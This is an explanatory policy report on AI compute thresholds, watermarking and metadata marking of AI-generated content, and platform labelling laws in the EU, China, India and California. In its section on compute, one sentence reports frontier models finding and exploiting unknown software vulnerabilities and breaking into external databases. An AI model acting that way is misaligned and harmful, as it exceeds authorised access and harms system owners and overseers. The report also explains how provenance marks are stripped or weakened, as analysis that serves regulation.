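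Models from 2025 provide some strong evidence for Hooker's point about speed. That January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, the base model used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. Epoch believes that o1 is above the threshold and that OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, are probably below it. These smaller models did much better at competition mathematics than GPT-4o, which Epoch estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train.

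Compute has a better record as a way to identify the developers who reach new capabilities first. OpenAI had several models above 10^25 before it released its small reasoning models, so the threshold would already have brought the company to a regulator's attention. In November 2026 Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that models had found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and broken into external databases. Risks that were hypothetical when Heim and Koessler wrote have become real in frontier systems, where they expected them to appear first. These cases don't show how much compute such abilities require, and developers of leading models rarely publish the compute totals needed to work it out.

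So a compute threshold works reasonably well as an early warning, but it is a poor way to identify every model that has a given ability a year later. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a sceptical article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, reached a similar view. It accepted thresholds as a temporary way to get a few large companies talking to the government, but expected them to be ineffective for rules that impose real costs.

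Hooker's alternative would catch models like R1, but it is flawed in practice as a first filter because a developer cannot know how its model ranks on a set of tests until it has built the model and seen that year's competitors. The index would work better as a second step, for deciding which models to examine more closely after release.

Counting compute during use toward the threshold is no easier. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of existing regimes, found that all of them impose duties based on training compute and none imposes any based on use. As an illustration, not a measurement, it suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the system uses repeated sampling and longer reasoning. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and compute during use. With equal weights, a hundred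 times more compute during use would make up for a hundred times less in training.

But customers decide how long a model works on a problem, often months after release. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a threshold that includes inference compute would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. The same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. The paper also notes limits on how far inference compute can replace training compute, because a model of GPT-4's level might not be able to use 100,000 times more compute well.

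### How lawmakers have adjusted the test

According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs*, neither Europe nor the United States explained why it chose its number. Heim and Koessler's 2024 analysis suggests that the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations covered existing frontier models, which then took between 10^25 and 10^26, while the 10^26 in President Biden's October 2023 executive order was meant for models that nobody had yet built. The Commerce Department proposed reporting rules under that order in 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. But the number survived in state legislation, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces back to the order. Grok-3 is well above 10^26, so a threshold meant for future models now covers models that companies have been selling for nearly two years.

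California added a revenue test to SB 53 to limit the number of companies affected. Legislators set it at $100 million in July 2025 and had raised it to $500 million by September. Most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The price of a given amount of compute halves about every two years, so on Heim and Koessler's figures, a 10^26 run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $19 million in 2028. Far more companies could then afford to cross a fixed compute threshold, but the revenue test would exempt most of them from the heavier duties.

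It also creates new gaps. A well-funded start-up can train a frontier model before it has sold anything. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports the worry that companies will stay just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to avoid the revenue threshold. A company couldn't avoid the revenue threshold by splitting in two, because the law adds up the revenue of affiliates. It could still stay below the compute threshold, and Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn fear that a developer might do so by stopping training early and releasing a more error-prone model.

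The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 used a different second test. It required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, with separate treatment for distilled models. As chips get cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so the effective compute threshold rises without anyone amending the law. That threshold would have been about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and more than 5 × 10^26 by 2028. New York dropped the cost test when it adopted California's thresholds in March 2026.

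Singer, Ziosi and colleagues consider it an open question which companies the law should cover. They see the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks, and the revenue test fits that purpose poorly. A start-up with a frontier model may have evidence as important as a large company's, yet it doesn't have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If evidence is the aim, a better rule would cover every developer near the frontier and require less paperwork from small ones.

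### Powers to change the number

The European Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, without new legislation. It can also designate a model below 10^25 as carrying systemic risk, using criteria such as the quality of its training data, its abilities and its number of users. The act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation, but must wait six months and bring new evidence, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page.

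Designation suits a model like R1, which is capable despite its low compute. But designation is slow because officials have to notice the model and build a case, while the compute presumption applies automatically.

California's SB 53 is less flexible. An earlier version would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power before passing the bill. That leaves the Department of Technology's annual review, which can only recommend changes.

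There is no public sign that anyone had used these powers to change a threshold or reclassify a model by early December 2026, so both numbers are still the ones lawmakers first set. The European Commission has done some of the preparation. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reports that the Commission's research centre published six studies in October 2025, on subjects including training compute and the use of a model's reach as a sign of systemic risk. By early December 2026, the AI Office had been able to enforce the rules for only four months, and Mätzler reports that its first formal step was to ask providers for information. California's first review is due by 1 January 2027.

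### The precedent of export limits on computers

The United States has managed a threshold like this before. In the 1990s the Commerce Department required licences to export fast computers to countries such as China and Russia. It rated speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which exporters calculated from the machine's design. Presidents Clinton and Bush raised the limit for civilian buyers in these countries five times in less than three years.

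| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers, in MTOPS |
| --- | --- |
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit did not change for almost four years while processors kept improving, and officials then had to rush to catch up. Congress had made the limit harder to raise. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries, and made the president wait 180 days after telling Congress before a higher figure could take effect. By 1999 the controls applied to desktop computers, and Apple ran an advertisement boasting that the government treated its Power Mac G4 as a weapon. Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days in 2000.

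MTOPS had also stopped measuring what mattered, and raising the limit did not fix that. A buyer could link several permitted computers into a cluster faster than any machine the limit blocked. In December 2000, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the control system ineffective. The Commerce Department replaced MTOPS in 2006 with "adjusted peak performance", which counts high-precision floating-point operations and gives extra weight to the vector processors used in specialised supercomputers. The department has had to raise the limit in the new unit several times too.

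AI thresholds have both problems. The Commission could respond to the growing number of models above 10^25 by changing the threshold in a delegated act. Even that takes time, and the largest models grow by about 40% during the three months in which the European Parliament and the Council may object. California needs a departmental report and then a new law. Distillation and compute at the time of use resemble the clusters. A lower threshold would catch some of these models, along with many harmless ones, but it would not make training compute a better measure of what models can do.

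Officials raised the export limits largely because foreign buyers could get equally fast machines anyway, so the controls achieved little. That reason for raising a limit doesn't apply to a safety threshold, since a model is just as dangerous when fifty companies can train it as when only five can. Heim and Koessler accept that regulators may raise a threshold to spare smaller companies, but point out that society then takes on more risk.

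The EU AI Act blurs this distinction by requiring the Commission to update the threshold in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms produce the same ability from less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Cheaper hardware lets more companies build a 10^25 model but doesn't change how dangerous the model is, which is at most a reason to raise the threshold. The Commission could cite this sentence to justify either change. A drafter can avoid this by stating whether the threshold should follow a fixed level of ability, the most advanced models of the day, or the number of companies a regulator can supervise.

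## How to require machine-readable marking of AI-generated content

A rule that tells companies to "watermark AI content" combines four duties that fall to different parties. The company whose system makes a picture must put a signal in it, and someone must supply software that reads the signal. Websites that pass the picture on must leave the signal intact, and someone must tell viewers what it means. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act gives the first two duties to providers. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, but the European Commission (2026) only encourages platforms to preserve marks in its guidelines on these transparency duties.

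"Watermark" is also the name of just one technique. Companies have four to choose from, and ordinary handling damages each of them differently.

### Signed metadata

The simplest mark is a statement such as "made by AI" that the generator writes into the file's metadata. Software calculates a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the picture, and the company signs the hash and the statement with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and if the picture has changed, its hash no longer matches the signed one. C2PA is an open standard for this kind of signed metadata from a coalition of technology and media companies. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, considers it the only technology that fits the EU's terms for signed metadata.

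False alarms are very rare with this method, because nobody can realistically forge the signature without the key. But the note is stored in the file, separately from the picture itself, so a screenshot creates a new file without it, as do many format conversions. Missing metadata doesn't show whether a picture is AI-generated, because a file that has lost its metadata looks just like one that never had any.

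### Watermarks in images and sound

A watermark is embedded in the content itself. In a simple version for images, software uses a secret key to generate a random pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel, and makes each pixel very slightly brighter for +1 or darker for −1. The detector uses the same key to recreate the pattern, multiplies each pixel's difference from the average brightness by that pixel's +1 or −1, and adds up the results. These mostly cancel out in an unmarked picture, but in a marked one the small changes all add up in the same direction.

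Suppose an image has 1 million pixels, the software changes each by one brightness level out of 256, and the pixels naturally vary by about 50 levels. The changes add up to 1,000,000, while the noise is about 50 × √1,000,000, or 50,000. The signal is 20 times the noise, which would practically never happen by chance. If someone crops the image to 10,000 pixels, the signal falls to 10,000 and the noise to 5,000. The signal is then only twice the noise, and about one unmarked image in 44 would score that high.

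Modern systems usually train neural networks to add and read the mark, but they face the same problem. Compression removes fine detail that viewers don't notice, which is the same detail that carries an invisible mark. Resizing and rotation move the pixels, so the detector has to work out how the pattern lines up before reading it. Audio watermarks are similarly small changes to a recording, and playing the sound through a speaker and recording it again weakens them. A stronger mark survives more of these changes, but if it is too strong, people can see or hear it. People can also often remove a watermark deliberately, so its absence doesn't prove that a human made the picture.

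### Watermarks in text

In text, the software has to hide the mark in the choice of words. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every candidate for the next token a probability. A method published by University of Maryland researchers in 2023 splits the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and the rest, with the split determined by a secret key and the previous token. The software then makes the green tokens a little more likely. A reader notices nothing, but the text contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

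A detector with the key can rebuild the list at each position and count. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green, and g of the text's T tokens are green, the detection statistic is:

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The numerator is how many more green tokens the text has than a typical unmarked text. The denominator is the usual size of random variation. The table shows the result when half the vocabulary is green and the software has raised the share of green tokens to 60%.

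| Length in tokens | Green tokens | z | Unmarked texts that score this high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 30 | 1.4 | About 1 in 13 |
| 200 | 120 | 2.8 | About 1 in 430 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 6.3 | Fewer than 1 in a billion |

The surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to the length of the text, but random variation grows only with the square root of the length, so short passages provide little evidence. A false-alarm rate of one in a million requires a z-score of about 4.75. If 60% of the tokens are green, reaching that score takes around 560 tokens, or a little over 400 English words.

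The mark is hard to detect in text that gives the model little choice of words, even when the text is long. After "The capital of France is", the model has only one good next token, whichever list it is on. Such tokens are green about half the time, as in unmarked text. Suppose the software achieves 70% green wherever the model has a real choice. If the model has a choice at every token, about 140 tokens are enough for a false positive rate of one in a million. If it has a choice at only half the tokens, the overall share of green tokens falls to 60%, and the text has to be four times as long. Source code, quotations and standard contract clauses leave even less choice. Rewriting also weakens the mark, because the new words are green only by chance.

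### Fingerprints and logs

Fingerprinting leaves the file unchanged. The provider calculates a compact description of each output, called a fingerprint, and stores it in a database. The fingerprint is designed to stay nearly the same when the file is resized or compressed. To check a picture later, the provider calculates its fingerprint and looks for a close match. For text, the provider can log the output itself and search for it, although edits make a match harder to find.

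A provider can identify AI-generated files by comparing them with a record of what its customers have made, even after the files have lost their other marks. But keeping this record costs money and creates a privacy risk. As the record grows, so does the chance that an unrelated picture happens to resemble one of its entries. The provider also can't record anything from a model that customers run on their own computers.

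### Article 50(2) word by word

The article requires outputs to be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The European Commission reads this as two requirements, so a provider that marks its output but offers no way to detect the marks has not complied.

The provider's technical solutions must also have four qualities, which the guidelines define roughly as follows:

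- **Effective:** they detect the provider's marks and let people tell its AI-generated content from other content.
- **Interoperable:** they work across companies and systems, so that people can detect AI content whichever technique its provider chose.
- **Robust:** they stay accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- **Reliable:** they are accurate in normal conditions, across all the kinds of content that the system produces.

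It is hard to meet all four requirements at once. A secret key makes a watermark harder to forge but prevents other companies from reading the mark. A more sensitive detector finds more damaged marks but also raises more false alarms. A study of text marking for the European Commission (2026) found existing methods close to meeting each requirement individually, but concluded that effectiveness, robustness and reliability still needed improvement. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025), which compares text watermarks against the European criteria, found existing ways of classifying the methods unclear, imprecise or incomplete.

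The words "as far as this is technically feasible" limit all four requirements. The Commission judges feasibility objectively, by whether usable technology exists for a given type of content, so a start-up can't claim that marking is infeasible because it has no engineers to install the technology. A later phrase lets providers take into account a method's cost, how hard a type of content is to mark, and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The Commission takes the state of the art to mean accepted good practice. Providers don't have to adopt experimental research, but they do have to keep updating their methods.

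Another paragraph of the article requires that people receive the information clearly, no later than their first exposure to the content. Nobody notices an invisible mark at first exposure. The Commission therefore defines "first exposure" as the moment a person decides to check the content and opens a detection tool. This makes the duty feasible, but it strains the ordinary meaning of the words and helps only people who are already suspicious.

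The guidelines also exclude several kinds of output, including source code, single words, captions and messages that only machines read. Summaries need a mark, but translations and grammar corrections don't, because they don't substantially change the user's material. If a chatbot writes a program and explains it in 300 words, the provider has to mark the explanation but not the program. According to Reed Smith (2026), the exclusions for source code, translations and short outputs became explicit only in the final version. The Commission's stated reason for excluding source code is that its intended readers are computers, not people, but the exclusion also removes some of the text that is hardest to watermark.

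### What the Code of Practice asks of providers

The voluntary code of practice for these duties came out on 10 June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board found it adequate on 8 and 9 July, as Reed Smith reports. As with the code for general-purpose models, providers that don't sign must prove compliance another way. Breaching the marking duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

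The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) accepts that in most cases no single technique meets all four requirements. It therefore asks for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark on images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Very short text needs no mark, but providers must watermark any text longer than 200 tokens.

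Short texts are hard to watermark reliably. Suppose a watermark makes a model favour "green" tokens, which make up half its vocabulary. For a false-alarm rate of one in a million, about 67% of the tokens in a 200-token text have to be green. A short story might reach that figure, but a factual answer probably won't. The Code acknowledges that text watermarks may be less reliable, and lets providers restrict the text detector to verified experts, including regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, until better methods arrive. Under that restriction, a university could run a student's essay through the detector, but the student could not.

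Otherwise, if the public may see the content, the public must be able to use the detector. The provider can publish a specification, release software or run an online service. The detector must be free, though a provider with fewer than 1 million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if the service is expensive to run. Regulators, fact-checkers and researchers never pay. The detector must report which type of mark it found and delete the content after checking it. A provider that closes without leaving a replacement must give its detector to the authorities so that they can still check the provider's old output.

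Each watermark needs its own detector, and IPTC says fact-checkers currently have to upload a picture to one company's tool after another. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make this easier. They can adopt a standard way of sending queries to the right detector, add a publicly readable signpost that identifies the detector, build a shared detector, or use a comparable method.

The Code is much weaker on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It encourages developers to build watermarking into these models but doesn't require it. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence need only advise users in the documentation not to tamper with metadata marks. According to Reed Smith, Article 50 covers a complete open-source AI system but not a model on its own. The duty to mark output therefore falls on whoever turns the model into a system, such as a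 small company that builds an image generator on a downloaded model. If somebody runs the bare model at home, there may be no provider with that duty.

Small companies get lighter paperwork and training requirements, but they still have to mark their output. The most useful concession lets a provider of any size rely on the marks, detectors and test results of the company that supplied its model. The provider remains responsible if these are inadequate.

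### How objections changed the drafts

In December 2025, the *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) proposed several duties. The *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) made them optional in March 2026.

| Measure | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
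| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watermarks built into open-weight models | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Signed certificate of origin for free-form text | Required | Encouraged | Absent |
| Fingerprints or logs | Required where other marks fall short | Optional | Optional |
| Software that recognises AI content without any mark | Required of model developers | Optional | Optional |
| Record of each step in making the content | Required where possible | Encouraged | Encouraged |
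| Extra watermark that anyone can read | Absent | Required | One of several options |

The chairs explained in March that they had made measures beyond the act's requirements voluntary. That was a strong objection to the open-weight duty, because Article 50(2) applies to providers of AI systems and does not cover how developers train models. There was also a technical objection, as acknowledged in the first draft's glossary, that a watermark in an open model has limited security because the key has to ship with the model in some form.

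Industry critics also opposed the two-layer requirement, arguing that it ignored the act's limits on feasibility and cost. The final text partly accommodates them by accepting one layer for free-form text, and for products such as car navigation systems if the output can't leave the product. It also lets a provider use a single technique that performs at least as well as two. The March version would have required independently verified benchmarks to prove this. The final text accepts the provider's own documented tests until recognised benchmarks exist, so an authority may have little evidence beyond the provider's results.

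WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, wanted the second draft to be stricter on open-weight models, the record of a file's history, public reporting and privacy. It pointed out that the draft raised privacy concerns about watermarks and logs but not about signed metadata, the most widely used mark. The final version tells providers to keep sensitive information out of the richer metadata it encourages, but the open-weight and file-history measures stayed voluntary.

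The rule for short text became easier to apply in the final text. The second draft exempted very short text if watermarking it would be too unreliable, and each provider would have had to judge that for itself. The final text uses a threshold of 200 tokens, which providers can count. But companies divide text into tokens differently, so the same paragraph could be 190 tokens for one provider and 210 for another. A limit in characters would have avoided this.

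### How many false alarms to allow

The Code requires low error rates but sets no maximum. A detector that checks 100 million human-made images a day would wrongly label 100,000 of them as AI-made at an error rate of one in a thousand, and 100 at one in a million.

How much people can trust a positive result also depends on how many marked images there are. Suppose the day's images also include 1 million that an AI system made and marked, and the detector finds only half of them because the rest have lost their marks. At a false positive rate of one in a thousand, the detector flags 600,000 images in total, and one in six of those is human-made. At a rate of one in a million, only about one in 5,000 flagged images is human-made.

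False alarms also multiply when people have to try many detectors. If a fact-checking service ran the 100 million human-made images through 50 companies' detectors, each with an error rate of one in a million, it would get about 5,000 false alarms a day. The public signpost would help because human-made images normally wouldn't have one, so the service wouldn't need to run them through any of the detectors.

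Stricter detectors miss more marked content. When 60% of the tokens in a text are green, reducing the false-alarm rate from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the length needed for detection from about 240 tokens to 560. Stricter rates also take more data to check. An inspector who sees no false alarms on 3,000 human-made images can be 95% confident that the detector's rate is below one in a thousand, but would need about 3 million images to confirm a rate below one in a million.

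The Code's second draft required providers to measure both false positives and false negatives (missed marks). The final text replaced this with "relevant metrics" such as the error rate, which its glossary defines as the probability of misclassifying content as AI-generated. A detector that never flagged anything would have an error rate of zero under that definition. The Code's general requirement to detect marks accurately rules out such a detector, but a legislature would do better to set a maximum for each type of error and specify which alterations a mark must survive.

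### Who marks their output

*Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (Rijsbosch et al., 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators before the duty began, checking separately for machine-readable marks and visible labels. Only a minority had adequate machine-readable marking.

Many companies have since promised to do better. About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026, roughly half of them small and recent companies, according to the European Commission (2026). By 18 November there were 266, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes image models. xAI and the image-generation companies Midjourney and Stability AI are not on the Commission's list. Adobe isn't either, although it helped found C2PA, so a missing signature doesn't show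 that a company leaves its output unmarked.

Text marking is at an earlier stage. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was adding watermarks to Claude's text in five products. Anthropic said it was working on ways for others to detect the marks, but it had not released a detector or said when it would. Until it released one, its text watermarks met only half of what Article 50(2) requires. City AM's *Even Claude says AI watermarking is no ‘silver bullet’* reported that Anthropic would eventually extend the watermarks to older models and that OpenAI was working towards marking text.

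## How to get a label in front of the viewer

A mark in a video file does nothing for the people watching unless software reads it and puts a notice on the screen. That software usually belongs to a social media platform, which had no part in making the video. The mark has to survive a download, perhaps some editing, and an upload before the platform can read it.

### One video from generator to viewer

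Suppose someone uses an AI generator to make a ten-second clip of a flood in a real city, then trims it and posts it. The generator's owner knows for certain that the clip is AI-made. Everyone who handles or sees the clip after that has to rely on information in the file or on what the uploader admits.

| Step | Who knows the clip is AI-made | How the mark disappears | Who has a legal duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
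| Generation | The user and the generator's owner | The owner adds no mark, or sells a version without one | The generator's owner |
| Download and editing | The user | The user crops out a logo, or software saves a new file without the metadata | In China, anyone who handles the label; in India, platforms that would let users remove it |
| Upload | The user, and the platform if it can read a surviving mark | The platform compresses the clip into a new file and drops the metadata | Platforms in China and India, and in California from 2027 |
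| Display | The platform, if it read the mark | The platform keeps the information to itself or puts it where few people look | The same platforms; in the EU, the professional user who published the clip |
| Viewing | The viewer, if a label appears | Somebody records the screen and posts the clip elsewhere | Whoever posts or hosts the new copy, under the same rules |

OpenAI's video app Sora, released on 30 September 2025, shows that labels can be missing or removed before a video is uploaded. The app put a visible logo, C2PA metadata (which the industry calls Content Credentials) and an invisible watermark on its videos. Within a week, according to Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025), people were posting tutorials on removing the logo. The version for software developers added neither the logo nor the metadata. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* found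 that the app's download button kept the metadata, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a file without it, so a user could lose the metadata by accident.

The invisible watermark was harder to lose, but at first only OpenAI could read it. In May 2026 the company announced a tool that lets anyone check a file, as AI Productivity reported.

### Tests on the platforms

In October 2025, for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), a reporter made a Sora video, confirmed that its metadata contained the words "Created using Generative AI", and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the metadata. Only YouTube added a notice ("Altered or synthetic content"), and viewers had to click through to the video's description to see it. One clip isn't enough to estimate how often labeling works, but this one should have been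 easy to label because the file carried a standard mark that several of these companies had helped to develop or promised to use.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test the same month. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169, about 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only content from its own AI tool. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

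Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, using tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models, so the content they missed must have come from Google's and Meta's tools. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA metadata to content from its own AI site. For these three platforms, much of the remaining problem may be in the files they receive. The device used for the upload also affected the result.

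Some experts think the platforms could show these labels if they wanted to. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that they have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow". The perfect score on OpenAI's files supports his claim, at least for files that arrive with their marks intact. The improvement between audits is weaker evidence that voluntary promises work, because India's labelling rules had taken effect a month before the second audit and the European and Californian deadlines were approaching.

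Both audits used content that the testers had made with well-known tools and had no wish to disguise. AI Forensics instead looked at what came up in searches on TikTok and Instagram. About half of the TikTok posts with synthetic images had a label. On Instagram, 3 of 13 did (23%), a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 5% and 54%. Accounts that specialise in automated AI content had produced more than 80% of the TikTok posts with AI imagery. A rule that relies on uploaders to declare their content therefore depends heavily on accounts that may earn more by not declaring it.

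### Four ways to assign the duty

China, India, California and the EU have each written a labelling rule, and they disagree most about what the platform has to do.

| | China | India | California | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 September 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Generators 2 August 2026; platforms 1 January 2027; new cameras and phones 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2026 |
| Content | Text, images, audio, video | Realistic images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Deepfakes; some text on matters of public interest |
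| Who must inform viewers | Generators and platforms | Generators and platforms | Platforms | Deployers |
| Must platforms check uploads? | Yes | Yes, if they have over 5 million users | Yes, for standard provenance data | No |

**China.** The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which the Cyberspace Administration and three other bodies issued in March 2025, require both a label that people can perceive and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads. If the metadata identifies the content as synthetic, the platform must label it as synthetic. If there is no such metadata but the uploader declares the content synthetic, the platform must say that it may be synthetic. If the platform finds only other traces of AI generation, it must label the content as suspected synthetic. This is the only one of the four rules that specifies how platforms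 should express doubt.

The accompanying national standard is also unusually specific. It requires label text on an image to be at least 5% as tall as the picture's shortest side, and a label at the start of a video to stay up for at least two seconds. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted guidelines on identification methods for AI generated synthetic video content* describes metadata instructions from China's cybersecurity standards committee, which include worked examples for each video format using common software tools. The instructions cover both the companies that generate videos and the platforms that distribute them, so both have the same specification. WeChat, Douyin and other large platforms announced labelling rules around the time the duty took effect. The regulator had begun a campaign against AI misuse months earlier, in April 2025, and missing labels were among its targets.

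However, the rules deliberately let a user ask a generator for a version without the visible label, provided the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the company keeps a record for at least six months. Film studios need an exception like this, but fraudsters can use it too, and the hidden mark is then the platform's main clue that the content is AI-generated.

India's IT ministry published a draft rule in October 2025 that set a minimum size for labels. IIPRD describes it as at least 10% of the surface of a picture or video, or the first 10% of an audio recording. This minimum is very easy to check, but following it would be absurd in some cases. On a vertical phone video of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, the label would be a band at least 192 pixels high across the full width. On an hour-long podcast, it would be a six-minute announcement.

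Some commenters objected to more than the label's size. WITNESS (2025) proposed a new definition of synthetic content and urged the ministry to align its approach with other countries. The final rules, published on 10 February 2026, dropped the 10% minimum size and no longer covered text. But they extended the duties from services that create synthetic content to those that let people share it. These could include messaging and cloud storage, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026). Large platforms must ask every uploader whether the content is synthetic, verify the answer by technical means before publication, and label content confirmed to be synthetic.

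The rules now required a label to have "prominent visibility" but set no duration. On 21 April 2026 the ministry proposed replacing that requirement with "continuous and clearly visible display" for the whole duration of the content, according to ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026). It is better to specify duration than area. An inspector can check duration just as easily, and the requirement works equally well for a ten-second clip and a feature film. However, a tiny label in a corner could still pass unless someone enforces "clearly visible".

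The rules took effect ten days after publication, far too soon for platforms to build a verification system. Outlook Business' *Govt Grants Social Media Platforms Time to Integrate AI-Labelling Tech* (2026), citing The Economic Times, reported that officials soon said they would give companies time before enforcing the rules strictly. In the meantime, the duty was binding and the assurance was only informal, which matters because a platform that breaks the rules can lose its "safe harbour", the legal protection from liability for what its users post.

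By August the government was less patient. It questioned Meta for two days, then held a technical meeting where officials asked why unlabelled synthetic videos were still available, according to Free Press Journal's *Govt-Meta Talks* (2026). They told Meta to take specific steps and report how well they worked. A platform under this kind of pressure can also get into trouble for flagging too much. Meta had just apologised for wrongly restricting a post by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, which it blamed on automated moderation.

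It is less clear how the rules apply to chatbots and other generators. The rules bind "intermediaries". According to *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), the government told Parliament in July 2026 that whether an AI service counts as an intermediary depends on what it does. Five months after the rules took effect, some companies still had to work out for themselves whether they were covered.

**California.** The AI Transparency Act of 2024 originally dealt only with generators that have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in images, audio and video, offer users the option of a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, added platforms with more than 2 million monthly users. From 1 January 2027 they must look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, make it "conspicuously available" to users, and not knowingly strip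 it where keeping it is technically feasible. (The Washington Post gave 2026 as the start, but that is when the generators' duties began.)

This duty directly addresses what The Post found, because a platform that discards C2PA metadata will be breaking the law. Compliance is easy to test by uploading a marked file and looking at the result. But the platform doesn't have to find unmarked AI content, so if the person with the flood clip used "Save as", a Californian platform may have nothing to show. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Platforms can't face cases until the duty begins.

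Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires a deployer who publishes a deepfake to label it. The act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Platforms that only host the deepfake have no duty under the article. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, lists marking deepfakes among the measures that the largest platforms may need to take against systemic risks.

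Deployers who sign the European Commission's voluntary code promise to place an icon or label, possibly with an acronym, where people will notice it immediately under normal conditions (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). They must embed it in the content itself unless the interface can display it on top. An embedded label is part of the picture, so it survives an upload that strips the metadata, although anyone can still crop it out. The code also encourages signatories to join a task force to develop a common EU icon.

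Two exceptions narrow the duty. If a deepfake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous" work, the deployer must still disclose it but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, such as in a film's credits. Text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

The largest gap is that the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A news site or business that publishes the flood clip must label it, but if a teenager posts the same clip as a joke, neither the teenager nor the platform has a duty under Article 50(4), however many people see it. National authorities have been able to enforce the article only since August 2026.

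### When an edited photograph counts as AI-made

Meta ran into this problem before any of these laws applied. In 2024 it began labelling pictures "Made with AI" when their metadata indicated an AI tool, and photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs. Some had only used an AI feature to retouch a detail. Meta changed the wording to "AI info", as SocialPilot's *How LinkedIn, Instagram, YouTube, and TikTok Are Downranking AI Slop* recounts. The new label was harder to call false but gave viewers less information.

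In these cases, the metadata accurately recorded which tool the photographer had used, but viewers took the label to mean that the scene wasn't real. Suppose an editor uses the same AI eraser on two news photographs, removing a lamp post from one and a politician from the other. The two files could have identical metadata and the same number of altered pixels. Only the second edit changes what viewers would learn about the event, and no software can reliably determine that from the metadata.

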